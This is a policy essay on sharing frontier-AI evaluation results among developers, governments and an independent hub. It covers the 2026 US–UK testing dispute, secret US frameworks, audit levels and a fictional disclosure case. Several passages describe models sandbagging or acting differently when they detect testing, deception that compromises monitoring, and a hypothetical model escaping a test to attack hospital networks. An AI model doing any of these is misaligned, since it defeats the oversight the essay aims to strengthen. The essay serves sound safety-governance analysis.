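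The lasting schemes encourage candour in different ways. INPO inspects its members, while NASA offers pilots protection from penalties. The banks' centre relies mainly on members' shared interest in stopping the same criminals. That works well enough for warnings that do the sender little harm, but the government's threat exchange shows that few companies may send them even then. For a result that could lose a developer a major contract, inspection or a contractual duty looks much more promising than goodwill.

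These conclusions rest on a biased sample. People write books about INPO because it survived, but schemes that fade away early seldom get an official evaluation. Failed schemes may also have had neutral organisations and narrow subjects. Lasting schemes may have emerged in the industries where sharing was easiest, because members faced a joint insurance bill or did not compete on safety.

Changes within a single scheme are better evidence, because the members and their business stay much the same. The FAA moved pilots' reports to NASA because it expected pilots to trust a neutral agency more, and the system then collected huge numbers of them. INPO had warned Peach Bottom for years, but the managers left only after the regulator closed the plant. These cases make it fairly likely that a neutral holder and outside pressure help, but they don't show that the two together would persuade a company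 to reveal a dangerous result about an unreleased product to its closest competitors.

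## Who would be shut out, and what would that cost?

Any scheme that limits who may read test results will shut out some people with good reasons to read them. The wartime rules shut out the French First Army, which spent six months doubting estimates it could not check. In 2026, even Britain was shut out for a time, because the White House did not want British testers to see new American models before its own testers had.

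### American testers first

On 24 September 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) adds that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House.

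The administration said it wanted to secure American systems before its partners got the models. Anthropic seems to have complied already. It had released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, leaving out UK AISI, and said it was working with the government to give access to more partners at home and abroad.

Britain had a similar experience in June, when the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls on Fable 5 lasted until July. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* lists a disagreement over a possible jailbreak among the reasons. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British ministers spent a weekend asking for an exemption, and that a source close to Trump gave them "zero chance". In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a foreign ministry official from the United Arab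 Emirates, another friendly government, asks for partners to have a part in the process, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

The director of GC&CS had a veto in 1943 because Britain had the source, but the White House had not built the models it wanted to hold back. Its claim rested on where the companies are based, and leading developers had for years been letting UK AISI test their models before release. So an exchange can still fail if one government objects, even when every developer consents.

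On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. American developers could again give the British early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters' account in The Straits Times. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had commented. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain and wrote that the British government was preparing to push for tougher security and international regulation.

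If the request had stood, a delay of a few weeks would have done Britain little harm while hardly anyone had the model. But the head start also does less for American security than it seems to, because British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and suppliers normally send a patch to all their customers at once. It helps mainly with weaknesses specific to American networks.

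The United States would also lose something. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The NSA has far greater resources, but Executive Order 14409 gives it a role only in testing cyber capabilities. If the United States shut out the British, it would lose the better-funded of the two civilian testers for biology.

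The reversal may not last, because it changed no law. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He thinks the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset, and could see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

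### CAISI stops publishing

The public lost access before Britain's testers did. On 9 June 2026 Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the executive order signed a week earlier. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's account, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those who gave the instruction, and his office later made the request about British testers.

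The best-known objection came from Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he asks Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd accepts much of the security case, praising the NSA's expertise and worrying about foreign governments stealing American technology. But he points out that CAISI's reports on serious security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models helped American businesses avoid them. Those reports gave away no American developer's secrets, so it is hard to see what the country gained by stopping them too.

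The pause outlasted at least the main part of the task officials had given as its reason. The White House finished its testing framework by 1 August, yet ABC News reported on 8 November that the centre was still not publishing. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent head, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

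Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Nobody has identified an altered finding, but outsiders have no way to spot one while the centre publishes nothing.

### The secret framework

The testing framework should have been easier to publish than test results, since it is a set of procedures for matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and which "trusted partners" get a model early. The executive order made the cyber benchmark secret but did not classify the framework. Even so, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official saying of the framework, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to ...". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework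 under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, subject to nine exemptions. It also asked who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the government was relying on. According to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group sued four government bodies on 1 September. The first release, of 132 pages, came within two weeks, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost all of it was greyed out.

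The two sides then agreed to narrow the request, but the government still refused to hand over the main documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter that the National Cyber Director's office sent on 30 October on behalf of all four bodies. They had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. One was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

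The government cited three exemptions for those seven pages. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, and Exemption 5 covers internal advice and legally privileged material. Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps the official spoke loosely, or only some passages are classified. Exemption 5 is also odd, because the government had already gone over the framework with several large companies, which makes it harder to describe as internal advice.

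A judge can examine the records in private and decide whether the exemptions apply, although American courts usually defer to the government about classified material. For most people, the law is too slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record backlog of requests and an average wait of 171 days for a simple request at the Department of Education, which is long enough for many AI scores to go out of date.

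### Is the secrecy justified?

The government has a strong case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them and so avoid the review. A foreign intelligence service could infer from them which attacks the NSA most fears, and perhaps which American systems are weakest. The exact threshold deserves some protection for the same reasons. A few parts of the framework may too, such as any description of how agencies guard models against thieves and disloyal staff.

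Hiding the rest is much harder to justify. The BRUSA partners kept their agreements secret because the existence of the work was itself secret. Here the executive order is public, including its provision that agencies may test a model for up to 30 days. Knowing who owns the intellectual property in a test, or how a power company applies for early access, would not help anyone break into a computer.

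In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling." "We can’t have secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech," he wrote. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful people invite corruption and avoidable mistakes. Nobody has shown corruption in this case, and avoidable mistakes are the more practical worry. For example, Congress overrode the atomic partners' Quebec Agreement in 1946 without knowing that it existed.

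The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a "covered" model and applies it. Under that arrangement, even a small error would be hard to catch. UK AISI admitted that a setup mistake had given OpenAI's Astra models a head start, so readers could allow for it. If the NSA made the same mistake in its classified benchmark, it might label an ordinary model as dangerous and delay it for weeks. A mistake that lowered the score would let a dangerous model through. The developer could not challenge the score because it could not see the test. The people best placed to find the error would be those who had made it, like the German specialists who kept assuring Admiral Dönitz that his ciphers were safe.

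### What METR saw

A review published on 20 October 2026 by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gives some idea of what outsiders can add. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) examined the evidence for Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.

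METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR also considered examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much and could not have found out. This is only one case, and withheld examples might sometimes make a company look better. But companies are tempted to publish the flattering examples, so someone outside the company should check its redactions even when there is a good reason for each one.

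METR told the public that the monitoring was weaker than it looked, without revealing the examples. This worked like a sanitised notice, and it was more useful than most because METR did not sell the product. But METR, like UK AISI, has no legal power to demand such material, so a developer that disliked a review could share less next time.

### Smaller developers, the states and the public

Secrecy about the rules gives large developers an advantage, even if nobody intends it to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the August framework. A start-up that the White House did not invite has to guess whether its next model will count as "covered", and cannot plan a release around rules it has never read. It also hears nothing from the Frontier Model Forum about new jailbreaks, so attackers whom the bigger companies have just blocked have good reason to try its model instead.

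Some evidence points the other way. The White House said it was talking to "many more" companies than those three, and Forlini reports that several smaller firms attended the 4 August meeting. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the review applies only to closed models, so the burden falls mainly on the leaders, and companies that release their weights avoid it. The leaders' advantage comes from knowing and shaping the rules.

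Choosing early users could distort competition more. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A security firm that gets a model for finding software flaws several weeks early can sell its customers something competitors cannot. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a regional electricity company could apply because it runs power stations, without needing political connections.

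American states are outside the federal compartment too, although they run universities, police forces and many emergency services. California may send incident reports to Washington, but the executive order's sharing clause does not mention the states. If a developer tells California in a confidential summary that a model poses little cyber risk, state officials may therefore have no way of learning that the NSA disagrees.

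How much the public would lose by being shut out depends partly on what publication achieves, which may be less than campaigners hope. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* reviewed 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluators published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 179 findings of significant risk in particular models or companies. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Governments took up 40 of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, but only one of the 40 led to binding action.

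Companies may have fixed more than this, because the study could not count fixes that were never announced. Even so, the numbers weaken the argument that publishing a result makes somebody act on it. Secrecy would also prevent studies like this one. The researchers could count the missing responses only because the findings were public, and nobody could do the same for CAISI's unpublished tests.

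### Scrutiny of the officials

Secrecy also protects officials from scrutiny. The same White House office took part in silencing CAISI, asked companies to keep models from the British, and refused to release the framework. It may have had a good security reason each time, but almost everyone who could check works for the administration or for a company that needs its goodwill. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued in June that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests was already undermining trust in its oversight of AI. Publishing the framework would have been an easy way to answer that charge.

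Companies can benefit from this arrangement too. A developer whose model did badly in a classified test would not have to explain the result to its customers, and the officials who allowed the model's release would not have to explain their decision. The Pearl Harbor investigators eventually found out who had received the Japanese messages, but only because the disaster had made Congress willing to ask.

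### Partial remedies

Cleared outside reviewers would help most with hidden errors. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes are not allowed to take much outside work, so they do not rely on developers for money. But they do rely on the Defense Department, and might hesitate to tell it that the NSA had got a test wrong. METR can criticise the government freely but needs developers to give it access. Using both kinds of reviewer would cover more of the likely mistakes but take longer. A six-week second review would exceed the 30 days the government has to test a model.

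Publishing summaries is a less demanding option. UK AISI's account of its network test shows how much a tester can release without publishing the details of an attack. But the organisation being examined often writes the summary, so a reviewer who has read the full version needs the right to say publicly if the summary is misleading, as METR in effect did.

Expiry dates would keep information from staying secret out of habit. The NSA released the main UKUSA papers in 2010, 64 years after the agreement. If AI evaluation scores became public automatically after some months unless someone gave a fresh reason to withhold them, officials would have to justify continued secrecy. An expiry date would be reckless for a hazardous biological method, and for a software flaw it would have to depend on when the flaw was fixed.

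Governments have opened up secret work before, usually under pressure. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* recalls that after revelations about American surveillance hurt technology companies' business abroad, the Obama administration declassified a large body of information, appointed independent experts to review the collection of signals intelligence, and issued new safeguards in 2014. Technology companies published counts of the government requests they had received. The review let outsiders examine one of the most secret parts of the government without ending its work, but it took a scandal and lost sales to make that happen.

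### What could pass between the United States and China?

China is outside every compartment discussed so far, but a developer in either China or the United States could cause an accident that hurts the other country. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks.

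Such a channel could carry a warning about an accident in progress. Suppose an American company's model escaped from a test and began attacking a Chinese hospital network. The US government could tell China that the attack was an accident, which internet addresses it was coming from, and when the company expected to stop it. Both sides would want the message to get through, because China might otherwise mistake the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate. China could also check much of the message against the hospital's own records. Afterwards, the two governments might exchange a general account of what had failed, such as a test computer left connected to the internet.

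The channel could not safely carry transcripts, harnesses or unfixed flaws, since each government has intelligence services that would use them. Neither country would want to send scores for unreleased models, because they would reveal how far ahead or behind it was. China could not verify even a sincere warning that a new model could help make a pathogen unless it received the details, which would themselves be dangerous. Without them, it might reasonably suspect that Washington was exaggerating to make Chinese developers slow down.

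Britain's disguised reports to the Soviet Union hid less than London thought, because John Cairncross was giving Moscow original decrypts. An American official who sends Beijing a trimmed account of an AI incident should consider that Beijing may already have the full account.

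## What would a workable protocol say?

Developers and friendly governments could exchange far more than Washington and Beijing could, but they would still need written rules on who sends what, to whom and how quickly. The illustrative protocol outlined here starts from the BRUSA rules of 1943 and 1946 and adds clauses from published proposals that cover parts of the problem. It assumes that most results go through a hub, an organisation that receives findings from every member and decides what to pass on.

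### Which BRUSA clauses transfer?

| BRUSA function | Transferable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope limited to listed enemy traffic | With changes | The list would name risks and tests, and leave out how members train their models |
| Grade set by the cipher | No | One AI test can yield both harmless scores and a dangerous method |
| Named access lists | Yes | They keep readers few and narrow the search after a leak |
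| Special channels and ciphers | Yes | Too many people can get into ordinary company email |
| Ban on anyone who could profit | No | It would exclude every developer |
| Cover before acting on a secret | With changes | Fixes must go out, but the hub can hide whose test prompted them |
| Liaison officers who read everything | With changes | Company staff should not read rivals' raw results |
| Prompt notice of a compromise | Yes | The people at risk need to act before attackers do |
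| Consent before passing on or downgrading | With changes | No company should be able to block an urgent warning |
| Amendment by mutual agreement | With changes | With six or more members, any one could veto every change |
| Exit | Nothing to transfer | The 1943 text has no clause on leaving |

The scope clause has to specify what a report contains. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US government reporting office, gives a useful list. A report would identify the developer and the model, state how sensitive the information is, and describe every relevant test, its results and the planned protections. It would also give the number, type and location of the chips used in training. A government might need those chip details, but a rival's safety team would not, so they should go no further than the hub. The report would leave out the model's architecture,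 training data and training techniques, which thieves could use to build a competing system.

A developer also has to know when it must report. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind says it will "aim to share" information with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, and that this "may include" evaluation results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company half marks for information sharing because this wording was vague. A firmer clause would set thresholds in advance and require a report within 48 hours after the developer's own team confirms that a model has crossed one.

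Developers could still avoid reporting bad results by not testing for them. A rule from the 1946 agreement could partly address this. An appendix released with the *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* required each country to keep the other informed of all its codebreaking, including any task it had cut back or stopped. Developers could likewise tell the hub which dangerous-capability tests they planned, ran and dropped. If a company dropped its hardest cyber test a month before a release, the hub could ask why. Rivals should not see this information, because they could use it to work out release dates.

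Three grades would probably be enough. Headline judgements, most scores for released models and the conditions of each test would be open. Unpublished test questions, most jailbreaks and scores for unreleased models would be restricted to named safety staff. Working attacks, unfixed flaws, hazardous biological methods and the best harnesses would be closed to everyone except the hub's analysts and the people able to fix the problem, though a hazardous biological method should normally stay with the team that found it.

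*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports treating harnesses this way. It describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". The drawback is that a rival with a weaker harness may test its own model badly and decide it is safe. The hub could run the better harness on the rival's model and report only the outcome.

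Showing a restricted or closed result to anyone new should normally require the sender's consent. If people face imminent serious harm, the hub should be able to send a sanitised notice without consent, but it should tell the sender the same day. No contract can stop a court or regulator from demanding documents, so legislators would have to provide legal protection. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes that companies should be able to report without risking regulatory liability, leaked trade secrets or reputational damage. That goes too far if it lets a developer report a dangerous model and keep selling it unchanged. A narrower law could bar regulators and plaintiffs from using the warning itself as evidence but let them use the developer's own test logs.

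A member that discovers a leak should tell the hub within a day, and the hub should tell whoever supplied the result. The same applies if a model under test sent out the files. The War Department text required caution before any response, which suits a leaked test question because the hub can quietly replace it. If an unfixed software flaw leaks, secrecy no longer protects anyone, and the hub should immediately tell users how to defend themselves, even if that means switching the software off.

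Members could let the hub change the thresholds and grades immediately, subject to a vote within a month, because the rules would fall behind the technology if every change had to wait for unanimity. Changes to the permitted uses of a rival's information should still need everyone's consent, since members will have sent results relying on those limits. A company that leaves should give 90 days' notice and remain bound by the rules on everything it has received. It should also keep receiving urgent warnings, because its customers would suffer if it missed one.

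### Who should hold the results?

| | Direct exchange | Government hub | Independent hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the raw results | Rivals' safety teams | Officials | The hub's own analysts |
| Main strength | Engineers can solve a problem together | Classified knowledge, and authority to act | No product to sell and no power to fine |
| Main weakness | It exposes the sender and its plans | The same government regulates and buys models | It needs others to provide money and access |
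| Best use | A fault that every developer shares | Nuclear and biological findings, and flaws in infrastructure | Routine warnings to rivals |

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, focuses on direct contact between developers, which he thinks allows deeper technical work than a body like the Frontier Model Forum can arrange. The projects he lists include joint tests, reports of near misses and shared computing power for safety work. He also notes that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already offers some protection to companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC of a joint research venture. If they later lose a competition lawsuit, the Act can limit what they owe to actual damages rather than three times that amount.

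Felstead thinks the act would probably cover jointly designed tests. It does not cover agreements to limit output, and its main protection applies to people making or performing a contract, so two engineers comparing notes on the phone might get no benefit from it. Members of a hub could presumably use the act if they set up their exchange as a joint research contract and kept prices and marketing out of it.

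*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* argues for a government hub. "Finders", who include developers, outside testers and independent researchers, would report to a coordinator. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to "defenders" such as government agencies, AI companies and DNA suppliers. By the proposal's estimate, an office of 15 people with about $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Developers could still talk to each other or to a particular agency.

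The US government has already built a similar system for software flaws, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Executive Order 14409 called for it, and the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws that AI has found, confirms them, removes duplicates and sends them out through VINCE, a disclosure platform belonging to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

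The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* notes that nothing in the announcement suggests Gold Eagle can force a company to fix anything, and that the White House did not say which agency runs it day to day. Companies that use it may also depend on the 2015 cybersecurity law for legal protection, and Congress keeps renewing that law for only short periods. Biological findings would need a separate route, since Gold Eagle deals with cyber flaws.

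A government hub that also tested models would cost much more than one that only sorted reports. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* summarises a proposal to expand CAISI. The expanded centre would need $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, partly for high-security computers. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also has plenty of other AI work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that nearly two fifths of the recommendations in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan involve the department.

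An independent hub that handles the reports and relies on government institutes to repeat the tests would probably work best. It could start with a budget closer to $8 million than to $155 million. Developers would have less to fear from it than from a regulator, and no administration could order its staff to keep quiet. Carnegie Mellon's institute is an obvious candidate in the United States, since it already reports flaws to software makers and the Federation of American Scientists names it among the centres that could check the government's AI assessments. The institute's dependence on the Defense Department would worry foreign members, so a British or European partner might have to share control.

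An independent hub can still fall under the influence of the companies it serves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends keeping safety specifications, infrastructure and evaluation separate from the start, and using only neutral, non-industry money to fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". A hub that followed this advice could charge members for secure computers, but could not use their fees to pay for setting the thresholds that trigger a report.

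### Notices that do not name the source

A sanitised notice has to give a rival a test or fix it can use, without revealing who needed it first. For a jailbreak, the notice might describe the kind of request that gets past a filter and include some harmless examples. Unlike the French First Army with its Ultra-based estimates, an AI company can check a notice by running the test on its own model, so it does not need to trust the hub much.

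Removing the developer's name from a finding may not hide its source. Suppose six developers belong to the scheme and one reports a finding. Each recipient can rule itself out, which leaves five possible sources. If only three members have models strong enough to have produced the finding, each of the two that did not report it has two possible sources left. If only two have such models, the one that did not report it knows the source.

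The BRUSA rules dealt with a similar problem by requiring a reconnaissance flight before an attack. A hub could ask a government institute to run the same test on several members' released models before it sends a notice. If a second model also succeeds, the notice can truthfully rest on either result. The hub could also send notices on a fixed day each week to every member, including the one that made the report, so that the timing and address list would give no clue to who reported it. Urgent notices could not wait for the fixed day, and padding the weekly ones with trivial items would create the "low-value noise" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about.

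Sometimes only one unreleased model has the capability, so retesting other models can't hide the source of the result. If rivals' models can't do the same thing, the rivals have nothing to fix yet, and the hub can warn software makers and other defenders first. If a rival's model already on sale has the same weakness, its users are in danger, and the hub should send the notice even though everyone may guess the source. Members should accept this rule when they join, because a company will find it much harder to accept once its own model has had a bad result.

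### Checking by repeating the test

A hub needs a way to find out whether a developer has left something out. A tester can repeat a test only if it has access to the model, and CAISI's agreements already provide for testing before and after release, according to NIST. It is unclear how much a tester can conclude from the access it gets.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies:

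| Level | Typical work | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of testing through the developer's ordinary interface, with some internal information | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months of work, with internal records, interviews and repeats of some company tests | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Years of monitoring, with full access to models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
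| 4 | Continuous checks on hardware and staff, including surprise inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

The paper loosely estimates that level 1 costs $300,000–600,000 and level 2 about $1 million or more. It recommends level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January, it judged that level 4 was not yet feasible. A sharing protocol should aim for level 2, because at that level a tester starts to catch companies that report only favourable results.

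Repeating even a sample of tests could make a company more willing to disclose damaging results. Suppose a developer runs 40 tests and misreports one, and the hub picks ten of them at random to be repeated. If repeating the misreported test always exposes the error, the company has a one-in-four chance of being caught. In the earlier model of repeated sharing, raising that chance from one in ten to one in four raises the largest loss a company would accept to disclose a result from 63 to about 158.

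Repeating the test will not always expose the error, because models do not succeed every time. If a model succeeds three times in ten, a tester who gives it five attempts will see no success about 17% of the time (0.7<sup>5</sup>). If it succeeds once in 50 attempts, a tester who gives it 20 will miss the capability 67% of the time. A rare success can still matter to an attacker who can make thousands of attempts.

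A mismatch between a developer's result and a government tester's does not prove that the developer lied, because the tester might have got a better result simply by using a better harness. The hub should first compare model versions, test conditions and the original logs, and ask the developer to explain the difference. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. A member that repeatedly refused could lose access to rivals' restricted results, though not to urgent warnings.

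Some models can tell when they are being tested, which causes a different kind of error. A model might deliberately do badly (sandbagging) or avoid harmful actions that it would take elsewhere. If the developer and the government run similar tests, both may be misled in the same way, so their agreement would be weak evidence. Testers can look for sandbagging by examining the model's internal activity and comparing its test behaviour with records of ordinary use. Neither method can reliably rule it out, so every notice should include how realistic the test was and which version of the model it covered.

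Testers also need to hide their questions from the developer, and the developer needs to hide its model from the testers. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner, could run a test without revealing the questions or the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with PySyft software, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Until it works on frontier models, testers will have to rely on contracts and supervised rooms, and replace any questions the developer might have seen.

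### Staff on loan

Telford Taylor was useful at Bletchley Park because he could read everything and knew what Washington needed. A hub needs both that access and that knowledge, but should divide them between different people. Its permanent analysts would read the raw results. Engineers on loan from the companies would help turn those results into tests, answer questions from their own employers and point out when a notice was too vague to use. These engineers would see the draft notice but not the transcript it was based on.

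A drawback of this arrangement is that the engineer who best understands an attack may work for a company that should not see the closed file, and the hub's analyst may miss a detail that she would have caught. In an emergency, the source could let one named person from a rival read the file, provided that person did no work on competing products for an agreed time. Companies already accept similar limits on the clean teams that handle merger data.

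*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that lead auditors hold no shares in the companies they audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. But few people have the right skills, and many of them own shares in AI companies, so the paper allows recent employees to do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction. A hub could make the same exception, but it should not let a recent OpenAI employee grade an Anthropic result, because the grade affects how widely an embarrassing result is shared.

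The length of a cooling-off period should depend on what the person has read. Six months away from related product work may be enough for someone who saw cyber scores, since those go out of date quickly. Someone who knows of an unfixed flaw should wait until users have had time to install the fix. The hub would have to pay people during this time, or few good engineers would join. Each member could promise to keep a returning engineer off certain projects, but members should not agree to stop hiring one another's staff, because that could break competition law.

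A security clearance allows a person to read classified material but does not remove a conflict of interest, such as an engineer's million dollars in a developer's shares. Most of the hub's work should stay unclassified so that the hub can employ foreign specialists, although export controls may limit what they can see. A few cleared analysts could deal with the nuclear agency and the NSA, and bring back instructions with the classified details removed.

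### From discovery to publication

A fictional case shows how these clauses would work together. On day 1, a developer called Alder tests an unreleased model on a simulated company network, with the safeguards off. In four of ten runs, the model takes control of the network through a previously unknown flaw in a remote-access program that many hospitals use.

On day 2 Alder's testers confirm that the attack works and store the logs where nobody can alter them. Alder limits the model to a short list of named staff. It reports the flaw to the program's maker and to Gold Eagle, neither of which needs to know how well the model did in the test. Alder's lawyers want to say nothing to the hub until the maker has a fix. The protocol gives Alder only 48 hours to tell the hub, but nobody outside the company knows about the result yet, so the scheme is most likely to fail here. Alder has a reason to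 comply, because the hub knows from the test register that it planned a hard network test this week.

On day 3 Alder sends its report. The hub closes the file describing the attack and the harness, and restricts the score. From day 4 to day 6 CAISI repeats the test at the hub's request, which CAISI's agreements with developers would have to allow. Alder's model succeeds in three of ten attempts. CAISI also tests released models from two other members, and Birch's succeeds in one of ten. Birch's customers may therefore already be able to use its model for such attacks.

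On day 7 every member, including Alder, receives this notice through the secure channel:

> Test whether your strongest released model can take control of a fully updated company network, starting from remote-access software. Allow at least ten runs of 24 hours each. If any run succeeds, limit long unattended sessions and watch for repeated login attempts. Report the result to the hub within three days.

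The notice leaves out the names of the program and both companies, the flaw, the harness and the scores. Birch may suspect Alder, but the notice could equally have come from CAISI's test of Birch's own model. Birch runs the test, gets two successes and tightens its limits on day 9.

A third developer, Cedar, stops after five runs because none succeeds. This is weak evidence, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail five times in a row 59% of the time. Cedar's engineer at the hub tells her colleagues they have not followed the instructions. Cedar then lets the hub run Alder's harness on its model in a supervised room, so Cedar never sees the harness. The model succeeds twice in ten runs, and Cedar adds the same limits on day 11.

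On day 12 a Cedar employee tells a friend that some developer has a model that can break into hospitals. Cedar reports the leak to the hub that afternoon, and the hub tells Alder before evening. The rumour contains nothing an attacker could use, so the hub makes no public statement. Cedar takes the employee off the access list.

The program's maker releases a patch on day 16. Hospitals receive an instruction to install it at once, with no mention of AI. The maker waits until day 46 to publish the technical details. Some small hospitals will still not have installed the patch by then. But attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, so a much longer delay would mainly keep defenders uninformed.

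Alder's model may also go through the government's 30-day review of covered frontier models. Alder releases it on day 70. The system card includes the headline judgement, the score and the fact that CAISI repeated the test. On day 180 the hub publishes the notice, the number of members that found the weakness and how long each took to respond, without naming them. The harness and full transcripts stay closed until a reviewer decides they would no longer help anyone attack a real network.

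*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a similar case, in which the developer reports its finding to the government coordinator, which passes it to CISA. CISA checks the finding and alerts the National Security Council. Agencies and the developer use the model to find and patch flaws in critical infrastructure. A year later an adversary builds a comparable model, and its attacks have little effect. Other developers receive no warning, although the proposal counts AI companies among the possible defenders. Under this process, Birch's customers would have kept their access to a model capable of the same attack during the patching.
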